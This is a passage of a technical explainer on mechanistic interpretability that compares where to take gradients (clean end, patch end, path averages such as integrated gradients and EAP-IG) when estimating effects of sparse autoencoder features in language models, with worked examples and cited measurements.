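# Where to take the gradient when estimating effects between a language model's internal features

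## What is being estimated, and why the point of the gradient matters

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers often begin by splitting a language model's internal activity into many simple elements, called features, and then ask which features influence each other and which influence the answer. They can test this directly by changing a feature and observing the result, but a model has far too many features to test them all. Instead, they estimate the influence from a gradient, which is the rate at which an output responds to a very small change. The gradient depends on the state of the model where it is taken. At another state it can be a hundred times larger, and the estimate grows with it.

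A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer represents each token position with a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. MLP layers process each position separately and contain an activation function, a fixed curve that maps each number to a new one. The simplest is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

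Attention layers carry information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. A head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from every position so far, the key, and gets one score per position. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of information from these positions.

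A forward pass is one run of the model from text to logits. A backward pass starts from a single output number and applies the chain rule back through the layers, which gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation along the way.

### Dictionary features and the error term

A single neuron is a poor unit of explanation because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead assume that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions. Its encoder computes a strength for each candidate direction, usually with a ReLU at the end so that no strength is negative. Its decoder reconstructs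 the activation by multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error, and a penalty on the total strength pushes most strengths to zero on any given token.

The result is a way of writing an activation vector x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here each v is a direction, each f is its strength on this token, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. A dictionary feature is one of the directions together with its strength. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it finds its features while predicting an MLP layer's output from its input. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average, fewer than 300 were active on a given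 token.

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the error term ε could account for up to 35%. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used SAEs that explained between 83% and 99% of the variance, depending on the layer, in Pythia-70M, a very small research model. They also kept the error term. With ε included, the right-hand side of the formula equals x exactly, so they could substitute it into the running model without changing any output and treat every feature strength and error term as a variable of the model. When they deleted the error terms in the residual stream, the model's performance suffered badly. The model therefore depends on the unexplained part, which no one can yet interpret. The LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* calls the error terms black-box nodes and suggests that they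 may be irreducible.

Effects have to be measured because a feature's activation strength is a bad guide to its influence. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which should continue with "Sacramento". The features that mattered most for this answer included ones for Kobe Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers, roughly the intermediate steps a person would take. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt. Of the ten most active features, three were among the ten with the largest effect.

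### The exact effect

To measure what a feature does, a researcher sets it to a different strength, re-runs the rest of the model, and compares the target before and after. This is activation patching. Its usual form takes two prompts. Marks and colleagues use "The teacher" as the original and "The teachers" as the contrast, and their target is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature for singular nouns would have a high strength on the original prompt, its clean value, and a strength at or near zero on the contrasting one, its patch value. With m for the target,

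exact effect = m(original prompt, feature set to its patch value) − m(original prompt).

The target can also be the strength of a later feature, in which case the same subtraction gives the effect of an upstream feature on a downstream one. That effect includes every path between the two. Often the researcher wants only the direct link, called an edge. Marks and colleagues define this by an intervention too. They set the upstream feature to its patch value, hold every node between the two at its clean value, and let only the downstream feature respond. They then score the edge by how much this response changes the final output.

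Where no natural contrasting prompt exists, researchers set the feature to zero. This choice is somewhat arbitrary for activations in general because zero has no special meaning there, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For a dictionary feature, zero means that the feature is absent, as it is on most tokens. Even so, using zero as the baseline measures a different effect from using a contrasting prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about Angela Merkel as leader of Germany with one about Joe Biden as leader of America. Patching between these prompts detects what differs between Merkel and Biden but misses anything that represents political leaders in general. A "political leader" feature that is equally strong on both prompts therefore has an exact effect of zero in this test, although setting it to zero might change the answer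 completely.

An "exact" effect is therefore exact only for a stated intervention, including its direction. Some researchers insert values from the original prompt into a run on the contrasting prompt, rather than the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two procedures are not symmetric and can identify different components.

Intervening on every feature takes a lot of compute, because each active feature at each position needs its own forward pass. With 300 active features per token, a prompt of 1,024 tokens would need about 300,000 forward passes for a single layer, and as many again for each additional prompt in the average. Intervening on finer units across a whole model would take even more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of that length in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Measuring edges adds further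 passes, because the nodes to hold fixed depend on where the downstream feature is.

### From an intervention to a gradient

Calculus offers a shortcut. Write a for the clean activation, δ for the change that takes it to its patch value, and M for the target as a function of that activation, with the rest of the input fixed. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out the Taylor expansion:

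M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the exact effect. The first term on the right, the gradient times the change, is the first-order estimate. The next term contains the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes. The estimate omits this curvature term and all later terms. If M were linear, the estimate would be exact. Otherwise, the error grows faster than the estimate as the change gets larger, because doubling the change doubles the first-order term but quadruples the curvature term.

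For dictionary features, the shortcut takes little compute. A feature enters the activation vector as fᵢvᵢ, so by the chain rule the slope of the target with respect to the feature's strength is the dot product of the gradient at x and the direction vᵢ. The estimated effect is this slope multiplied by the change in the feature's strength, which is its patch value minus its clean value. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all the features, and Marks and colleagues put the total at two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. When the gradient is taken at one endpoint, this method is called attribution patching, and its accuracy varies a good deal from one part of a model to another.

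The linearization point is the activation at which one computes the gradient. The expansion above uses the clean value, which is convenient because the model has to run there anyway. One could also expand around the patch value and work backwards, choose a point in between, or average the gradients at several points, as integrated gradients does. All of these methods approximate the exact effect by multiplying a slope by the same change δ, so their estimates differ only when the slope varies between the clean and patch values.

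### A running example

Kramár and colleagues note that when only one key varies, an attention head's softmax reduces to a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). This curve gives the attention weight on that key's position when the scores of all other positions are fixed. The variable a is the position's score advantage, which is its own score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. At a = 0, the position gets half the weight.

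Suppose that a dictionary feature at this position raises a by one for each unit of its strength, and that patching reduces the strength from 8 to 0. The score advantage a then falls from 6 to −2, and the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a true change of about −0.878.

| Score advantage a | Attention weight | Slope at this point | Change in weight since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
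| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | – |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.016 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.101 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.381 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | −0.381 |

The slope at a = 0 is about a hundred times the slope at the clean value, a = 6, where the head already gives the position nearly all its weight and a slightly lower score makes hardly any difference. This is called saturation, because the function is nearly flat there even though a large enough change in the score would matter a great deal. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has moved by about log(1/α). In the example, all the other positions together start with a weight of about 0.0025, and log(1/0.0025) is almost exactly 6. The score advantage has to drop by that much before their combined weight equals the position's own, and the first quarter of the drop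 accounts for less than 2% of the total change.

Linearizing at some points would give the exact effect. The true change divided by the distance travelled is an average slope of about 0.110, and the sigmoid has this slope at a ≈ 1.94 and a ≈ −1.94. The mean value theorem guarantees at least one such point for a smooth function of one variable. But finding it requires the average slope, which already gives the exact effect when multiplied by the distance.

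### A small change, a complete replacement, a joint change

Different questions are easy to confuse here because they share the same experiments and vocabulary. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a notation that separates them. Let F(t₁, t₂, …) be the target when each component i has moved a fraction tᵢ of the way from its clean value to its patch value. When every t is zero, the model runs as normal.

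The effect of a small change is the derivative of F with respect to one t, taken at zero. The effect of a complete replacement is F with that t equal to one, minus F with every t at zero. In the running example, lowering a by 0.01 from its starting value of 6 lowers the weight by about 0.000025, while moving it to −2 lowers the weight by 0.878. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change, but it only approximates the effect of a complete replacement, and the approximation is sometimes very poor.

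A joint change sets several of the t's to one together, and its effect can't be determined from the effects of single replacements, even when those are exact. Multiplication is one reason, and *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) points out that attention contains many multiplications. Suppose the output is the product of two activations with values 2 and 3. Setting either to zero changes the output by −6, so the single effects add up to −12, but setting both to zero also changes it by −6. The gap of 6 is the product of the two changes, (−2) × (−3), which is missing from both single effects and from the first-order estimate.

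*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing in a real model, using attention heads instead of dictionary features. The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, and the task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. Earlier work had identified 26 of the heads as the circuit responsible for this behaviour. Replacing the activations of those 26 heads lowered the right name's score relative to the wrong name's by 4.75, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced. These are all exact interventions, so a better linearization point would not remove the discrepancy.

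Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Checking even the pairs takes a lot of computation, because 300 active features on one token form 44,850 pairs. Researchers nonetheless build circuits by ranking features by their single effects and keeping the highest-ranked ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose own method estimates single effects, note that low error on those estimates does not imply a faithful circuit when the components change together.

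## One gradient at one endpoint

Attribution patching computes one set of gradients, at activations from a run the model has already done, and uses it to estimate the effect of every feature. It began as an unfinished project at Anthropic. Nanda later wrote it up in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find candidates for more rigorous tests. The mathematics is older. Kramár and colleagues cite work from 2016 and 2017 that used similar expansions to decide which parts of a neural network to delete. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note that the formula is essentially the same as an earlier one for scoring how much each input token matters.

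### The procedure

1. Run the model on the original prompt, store the activation vectors, and use the SAEs to compute each feature's clean value.
2. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and compute each feature's patch value.
3. Return to the first run and make one backward pass from the target. This gives g, the gradient of the target with respect to each activation vector.
4. For each feature, multiply the slope along its direction by the change in its strength:

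estimated effect = (g · v) × (patch value − clean value)

When the patch value is simply zero, step 2 drops out.

Here v is the feature's decoder direction, and g · v is the activation gradient projected onto it. Suppose an activation vector has three entries, its gradient is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The slope g · v is then 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, so lowering the feature's strength from 8 to 0 should change the target by about −3.5.

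Step 4 doesn't require running the model again. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which brings the total to about four forward passes. Patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many.

With dictionary features, step 3 fails if the software recomputes the error term ε (the activation minus the reconstruction) whenever a feature changes. The change in ε then cancels the feature's effect on the reconstruction, so the activation vector stays the same and every feature's gradient is exactly zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by holding ε constant while computing the feature gradients.

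*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) explains that one backward pass is also enough for edges that end at the same component. The component's input is the sum of what arrives along its edges, so the derivative with respect to any one edge equals the derivative with respect to the sum. This works when the target is the model's final output, but if the target is a later feature, the backward pass has to start from that feature.

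### The clean end and the patch end

In the running example, the patch lowers the score advantage a from 6 to −2, and the attention weight falls by 0.878. The slope at the clean end is 0.0025, which gives an estimate of −0.020. The slope at the patch end is 0.105, which gives −0.840. The patch-end estimate is much closer here, partly by luck. The table shows the same calculation for features with stronger and weaker effects on the score, each patched from a strength of 8 to 0.

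| Change in a per unit of strength | Path of a | True change in weight | Clean-end estimate | Patch-end estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 to 4 | −0.016 | −0.005 | −0.035 |
| 0.75 | 6 to 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −1.500 |
| 1 | 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.840 |
| 1.5 | 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

In the second row, the patch-end estimate is −1.5, but an attention weight lies between zero and one, so it can't fall by more than 1. In the last row, both ends lie on flat parts of the curve, and both estimates are about 3% of the true effect.

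The direction of the error depends on how the curve bends. If the slope gets steeper from the clean value to the patch value, the gradient at the clean value underestimates the effect and the gradient at the patch value overestimates it. If the slope flattens, the errors are reversed. In both cases the true effect lies between the two estimates, as it does in the first two rows. On the path to −2, the slope steepens until a = 0 and then flattens, so both estimates are too small.

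For a small enough change, the two errors have nearly the same size and opposite signs, because the curvature term has opposite signs at the two endpoints. Averaging the two gradients therefore cancels most of the error. Hanna and colleagues tried this on edges between attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, averaging the gradients from the original and contrasting prompts. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than circuits found with the original prompt's gradient alone. For large changes, the cancellation is incomplete. In the running example, the average gives −0.430, about half the true effect.

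The patch end is also hard to use in practice. To reach it exactly, a researcher has to set this one feature to its patch value and re-run the model, but that run already gives the exact effect the gradient was meant to estimate. Taking the gradient from an ordinary run on the contrasting prompt takes less compute, but all the other features have changed in that run as well, so the gradient can differ a lot from the one at the true patch end.

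Nanda's original version uses the gradient from the contrasting prompt, but it also reverses the experiment by estimating the effect of inserting a value from the original prompt into the contrasting run. It therefore still takes the gradient where the intervention starts. Kramár et al. and Syed et al. start from the original prompt and take the gradient there. Anyone comparing "clean" and "corrupted" gradients therefore has to state which intervention's effect the gradients are meant to estimate.

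Underestimates do more damage than overestimates in the usual workflow. Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend checking the highest-ranked candidates with real interventions, which exposes unimportant features with large estimates. But a feature with an estimate of −0.020 and a true effect of −0.878 would probably rank too low to be checked.

### Why KL divergence gives zero

One popular target makes the clean-end estimate useless for every feature, however smooth the model is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities q are from the original probabilities p:

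KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Hanna and colleagues note that the KL divergence suits any task because it needs no choice of right and wrong answers. But it is never negative and equals zero when nothing has changed, so the unmodified run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to a token's logit is q − p, where p is the token's probability in the unmodified run and q is its probability in the run being differentiated. In the unmodified run q equals p, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to every feature is zero.

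The effects are real, but the first nonzero term in their Taylor expansion is the curvature term. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Changing the difference between their logits by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.00125, and changing it by 1 produces about 0.120. The divergence grows roughly a hundredfold when the change grows tenfold, so a straight line through the starting point can't fit the curve.

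Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using targets such as the difference between two logits, which generally has a nonzero slope at the clean end. Another solution is to take gradients at points other than the clean end. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses path-averaged gradients partly for this reason.

### Accuracy for edges between whole components

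Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for edges in a four-layer model without MLP layers, on the task of completing documentation for Python functions. They chose this task because the model was small enough to patch the edges one by one. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, from which they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

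The slope alone doesn't support that conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and dividing the slope of 0.531 by 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1.02. The estimates and the exact effects therefore varied by about the same amount. The low slope comes from poor agreement on individual edges, which a uniform correction factor of one half would not fix.

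For some edges, however, the gradient at the clean end clearly overestimates the effect. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of the most extreme outlier from its clean value to its patch value. The logit difference rose at first and then levelled off, so the tangent at the clean end overestimated the small true increase. They show similar curves for other edges, all of which start at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. Their explanation is that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. The gradient at the clean end measures the effect of a small step towards such an average, whereas the real intervention replaces one normal embedding with another.

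Edges chosen using these estimates still matched known circuits well. Averaged over three tasks, they matched better than edges chosen using ACDC, an established method that tests edges with exact interventions. This is possible because choosing a circuit only requires the important edges to score above the unimportant ones. Hanna and colleagues also found that the estimates for individual edges were poor in GPT-2 small.

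### Accuracy for dictionary features

Marks and colleagues tested the method on dictionary features. They used 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete". They compared the estimated and exact effects of Pythia-70M's SAE features and error terms, at each token position, on the model's choice of verb. The estimates were generally good, except in the first MLP layer (layer 0) and the residual stream in the early layers, where the clean-end gradient gave values that were too small. Their main experiments used path-averaged gradients, which were much more accurate there.

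Nanda had already found bad estimates when patching the whole output of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small. Nanda suspects that this layer works as an extension of the token embeddings, which presumably form a set of separate points with nothing meaningful in between. Marks and colleagues' data suggest another reason. On average, only about 5 features of their first MLP layer are active on a token, compared with 69 to 160 in the other MLP layers, so removing one feature changes the layer's output a lot. This can't explain the bad estimates in the early residual stream, though, where about as many features are active as in later layers.

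Zhang and Wang made the most precise measurement, using GPT-2 small and 50 prompts like the one about John and Mary. They split the residual stream at layers 5 and 9 into SAE features and kept every feature whose exact effect was larger than 0.00000001, which left about 2,500 per layer. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, so the scatter around the best-fit line was about 1.4% and 2.8% of the spread of the effects. Adding a curvature term removed 81.5% of the average error at layer 5 and 85.5% at layer 9.

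These correlations are impressive, but they describe the features with large effects better than the rest. The threshold for inclusion was so low that many features may have had almost no effect, and a few large effects can dominate a correlation. The estimate for a feature with a small effect could be wrong by a factor of two without visibly lowering the correlation. Both layers are also in the middle or later part of a 12-layer model, so the result is compatible with the failures that Marks and colleagues found near the input.

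### Why single features are easier

Zhang and Wang also measured whole components in GPT-2 small, where the first-order estimate had a median error of 42% for the full residual stream and 5% for attention heads. Errors for individual heads could be much larger. One head that detects repeated names had an exact effect of 0.77 but an estimated effect of 0.17, which moved it from 7th to 27th in the ranking. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect gradients to work better for small components than for whole layers.

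The main reason is the size of the change, since the curvature term shrinks faster than the first-order estimate as the change gets smaller. Suppose the curvature term is 40% of the first-order estimate when a whole activation vector is replaced. A change one fiftieth as large in the same direction has one fiftieth of the first-order estimate but only 1/2,500 of the curvature term, so its relative error is 0.8%.

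Real features point in different directions, which brings in the interactions between them. Write the total change as δ₁ + δ₂ + …, with one piece for each feature and one for the error term. The curvature term for the whole vector is then

½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ

The first sum contains the errors of the single-feature estimates. The second contains only pairs, so no test that changes one feature at a time can detect it. When there are many small pieces, most of the curvature can be in the pairs.

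So good estimates for single features don't make the estimate for the whole vector any better. The first-order estimates for all the features at one layer and position, plus the one for the error term, add up to the estimate for the whole activation vector. If each of these estimates is nearly right but their total is 42% off, the exact single effects must also add up to a total about 42% off the whole vector's true effect. Part of that gap may come from the error term, which is one large piece with its own curvature. The rest would come from interactions, and a more accurate gradient for each feature would not remove it.

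The estimate can also be poor for a small unit. Zhang and Wang found a median error of about 33% for single MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, patched before the activation function. In Pythia-410M the median error was 35% before the activation function and only 4% after it. Only the earlier patch passes through the activation function, which is sharply curved. A dictionary feature in the residual stream usually contributes only a little to the input of any one neuron or attention head, but the estimate can still be badly wrong for a feature that determines whether a particular neuron switches on.

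This matters for effects on a downstream feature, which neither of the two feature tests measured. Both tests measured the effect of one feature on the model's final output, using small models and short, regular sentences. The strength of a downstream feature depends on an encoder with its own activation function, which adds curvature that Zhang and Wang leave to future work.

Marks and colleagues estimate edges between features, but they tested accuracy only for the effects of single features and error terms on the output. For an edge between neighbouring parts of the model, they multiply the change in the upstream feature by the slope of the downstream feature with respect to the upstream one, and by the slope of the output with respect to the downstream feature. They take both slopes at the clean values. If each slope is 20% too small, the estimate for the edge is 36% too small, and if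 the downstream feature is on a flat part of its activation function, the estimate is zero.

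## Averaging gradients along a path

One can average the gradients at several points between the two endpoints instead of using the gradient at just one endpoint. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method, called integrated gradients, to determine how much each pixel or word of an input contributes to a network's output. Interpretability researchers later applied the same formula to internal activations.

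### Why the average slope gives the exact effect

Write g(s) for the value of the target when one feature has strength s and the rest of the model re-runs as usual. Let c be the feature's clean value and p its patch value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in g is the integral of its slope from c to p. If t is the fraction of the way travelled, then s = c + t(p − c), and the theorem becomes

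g(p) − g(c) = (p − c) × ∫₀¹ g′(c + t(p − c)) dt

The left side is the exact effect, and the integral on the right is the mean slope between the two values. For a single feature, the path-averaged gradient therefore gives the exact effect with enough points, however sharply the curve bends.

The theorem also holds for functions with kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient taken there gives x no influence. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its mean is ½, and multiplying that by the path's length of 2 gives the correct change of 1. The theorem fails for functions with jumps, which some types of dictionary feature have.

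In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points. For a single smooth function, this approximation is the only source of error. In the running example, the score advantage a falls from 6 to −2 and the exact effect is −0.878.

| Points used | Values of a | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each quarter | 6, 4, 2, 0 | −0.750 |
| End of each quarter | 4, 2, 0, −2 | −0.955 |
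| Middle of each quarter | 5, 3, 1, −1 | −0.890 |
| Middle of each tenth | 5.6, 4.8, …, −1.6 | −0.881 |

The clean-end gradient gave −0.020, so even the worst row is much better. The placement of the points also matters. With four points, the error is 15% using the start of each interval and about 1% using the midpoints. For a smooth curve, doubling the number of points roughly halves the error for starting points or end points, but cuts the midpoint error to about a quarter. Midpoints take no extra compute, yet the published formulas for language models mostly use sets of points that include one end of the path.

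Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the integral, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Researchers who study the internals of language models typically use five or ten.

### Several features moving together

Now suppose that several features move from their clean values to their patch values at the same time. Let F be the target, and let c and p list the clean and patch values of all these features. Feature i gets the score

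IGᵢ = (pᵢ − cᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at c + t(p − c)

By the chain rule, F changes along the path at a rate of Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 shows that the scores add up to F(p) − F(c), the effect of the joint change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness is appealing because each score can be read as a portion of the total change. Completeness also provides a check on numerical error. If the scores don't add up to the measured change, the integral was approximated with too few points.

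But completeness determines only the sum of the scores. In the earlier example, the output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. When both shrink to zero together, the slope with respect to the first activation is the current value of the second, which averages 1.5 along the path. The first activation's score is therefore −2 × 1.5 = −3, and the second also gets −3. These scores add up to −6, the effect of setting both activations to zero, but setting either one to zero alone would also change the output by −6.

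Sundararajan and colleagues describe a case with an even wider gap. The output is the smaller of two numbers, and the path runs straight between (0, 0) and (1, 3). The first number is smaller all along the path, so it gets the whole score and the second gets nothing, even though setting only the second number to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A method from economics that changes the inputs one at a time, and averages over every possible order, gives each number half of the total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

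One defense of the straight path relies on axioms. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight path always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms are also a poor fit for estimating exact effects, because they are about dividing up one joint change, whereas a feature's exact effect comes from changing that feature alone.

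### The formula for dictionary features

Marks and colleagues apply the method to SAE features and error terms. For a node with activation a, their formula amounts to

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_clean) × (1/N) Σ ∇m, with the gradient taken at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch

They use N = 10 points, with α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. The points include the patch end but not the clean end, which would give −0.915 in the running example.

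Anyone re-implementing these methods should check the normalisation. The equation printed by Marks and colleagues leaves out the factor 1/N. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses a later version that sums eleven gradients and divides by ten. Scaling all the estimates by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of the features, but it does change which features pass a fixed threshold.

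Using the formula for a single feature would waste compute, because it takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while one forward pass with the feature at its patch value gives the exact effect. Path averaging saves compute only if many features share the same passes, and there are limits on which features can share them.

A researcher can't use the same pass for two features if one is downstream of the other. If the researcher fixes a feature in layer 2 and a feature in layer 4 at the middle of their paths in the same run, the later feature no longer responds to the earlier one, so the earlier feature's gradient omits every route through the later feature. If the researcher fixes the whole residual stream in layer 4, nothing before that point can affect the output, and all earlier features get a gradient of zero.

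Marks and colleagues therefore need separate passes for each stage of the computation, and the number of passes grows with the number of points times the model's depth. Pythia-70M has six layers, with SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each, plus one on the embeddings. With ten points for each of these 19 locations, the method takes about 190 forward and backward passes, compared with one backward pass for attribution patching. Marks and colleagues say that this is feasible because their models are small.

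Features in the same place can share passes because none of them is upstream of another. But they then all move together, at every token position, and each feature's gradient comes from a model in which its neighbours have changed too. Suppose that in the running example two features each add 4 to the score advantage, which starts at 6:

- Removing one feature lowers a from 6 to 2, so its exact effect is −0.117.
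- The clean-end gradient estimates −0.010 for each feature.
- If both features move together, the mean slope covers the whole path from 6 to −2, and each feature gets −0.439.

The shared path overestimates the single effect almost fourfold. Using more points would not help, because the estimate of −0.439 is exactly half of the joint effect of −0.878. Checking the total with one extra forward pass that sets all the features to their patch values would not reveal the overestimate.

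How much this matters depends on how strongly the features interact. It may do little harm in the first MLP layer, because few features are active there on any one token. Path averaging helped Marks and colleagues in that layer, but their edge estimates don't use it.

Hanna and Mueller used the formula with a patch value of zero to study sentences with two possible readings. The opening "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. They estimated how setting each SAE feature in Pythia-70M to zero would change the difference in probability between these two continuations, again using ten steps, and kept the features with an effect above 0.1. This left 65 features for sentences of this type and 155 for another type.

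Many of these features responded to syntactic structure, and each of the two readings had some features supporting it. Together, though, the features reproduced the model's preference poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the circuits scored 3.48 and 0.20, which Hanna and Mueller take as a sign that important features are missing. The scores measure the features' joint effect, so they can't be used to tell whether the individual estimates were wrong.

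### Moving the input embeddings

Hanna and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It moves only the input:

1. Blend the embeddings of the original prompt with those of the contrasting prompt, in several proportions.
2. Run the model on each blend and let it compute all its activations as usual.
3. Make one backward pass per blend, and average the gradients at the input of each attention head and MLP layer.
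4. For each edge, multiply the average gradient at its downstream end by the difference between the upstream component's activations on the two prompts.

This version holds no internal activation fixed, so all the edges can share the same passes. Five blends take five forward and backward passes, whatever the depth of the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call this version "inputs" and the layer-by-layer version "activations" in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Both are called integrated gradients, but they take the gradient in different states of the model.

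| What moves | Passes with N points | One feature's score in the two-feature example | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | N per feature | −0.117, the exact effect | Not the joint effect, in general |
| All features in one place | N per place | −0.439 | The effect of replacing them all |
| The input embeddings | N for the whole model | Depends on the earlier layers | No fixed total for internal features |

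EAP-IG mixes in more changes than the other versions, because the earlier and later layers respond to the blended input too. Another problem is that although the embeddings move in a straight line, an internal activation can take any route between its two values. Suppose the feature in the original running example keeps its full strength of 8 in the first three of five blends and is off in the other two. The five gradients then come from a = 6, 6, 6, −2 and −2, and the estimate is −0.348 instead of −0.878 because none of the blends lands on the steep part of the curve.

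A true path integral would weight each gradient by how much the activation changes at that point on the path. EAP-IG instead multiplies the unweighted average of the gradients by the total change in the activation, so completeness holds for the embeddings but not for the activations inside the model.

Measurements on GPT-2 small confirm that EAP-IG doesn't reliably estimate single effects. Hanna and colleagues compared its edge scores with the results of exact interventions. Its average error was generally a little smaller than that of clean-end gradients, but its ranking of the edges agreed significantly less well with the exact ranking.

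Even so, EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from clean-end gradients on all six tasks. The difference was clear for subject–verb agreement, where the clean-end circuit performed poorly although it overlapped heavily with the circuit from exact interventions. Hanna and colleagues suspect that it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer. Clean-end gradients also underestimated the effects of dictionary features in the same part of Pythia-70M.

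A method can rank single effects worse and still find better circuits because the two are tested differently. Researchers test a single effect by replacing the activation of one edge in an otherwise normal run, but they test a circuit by replacing the activations of all the edges outside it at once. A gradient from a blended input describes a model in which everything has partly changed, which may be closer to the circuit test than to the single-edge test.

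Hanna and colleagues also varied the number of blends from 2 to 50 on three of the tasks. Two were too few, but three or more gave about equally good circuits. To explain why so few are enough, the researchers suggest that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral, and that the activations on two similar prompts are probably closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as the other endpoint in computer vision.

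The points between the two prompts may not be needed. EAP-IG beat simply averaging the two prompts' gradients only on subject–verb agreement. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) used that two-point average to find where in a model to evaluate SAEs, because it takes less compute and their prompts differed in only one attribute.

Hanna and colleagues also tested a version found in the code of AutoCircuit, a software library for finding circuits. It blends every component's current output with its output on the contrasting prompt in the same pass. The current output already reflects the blending in earlier layers, so the changes accumulate with depth. This version did worse than EAP-IG on every task except completing sentences with the right name. EAP-IG is still used, for instance in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) to find the circuits in which to edit a model's knowledge.

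### Choosing the other endpoint

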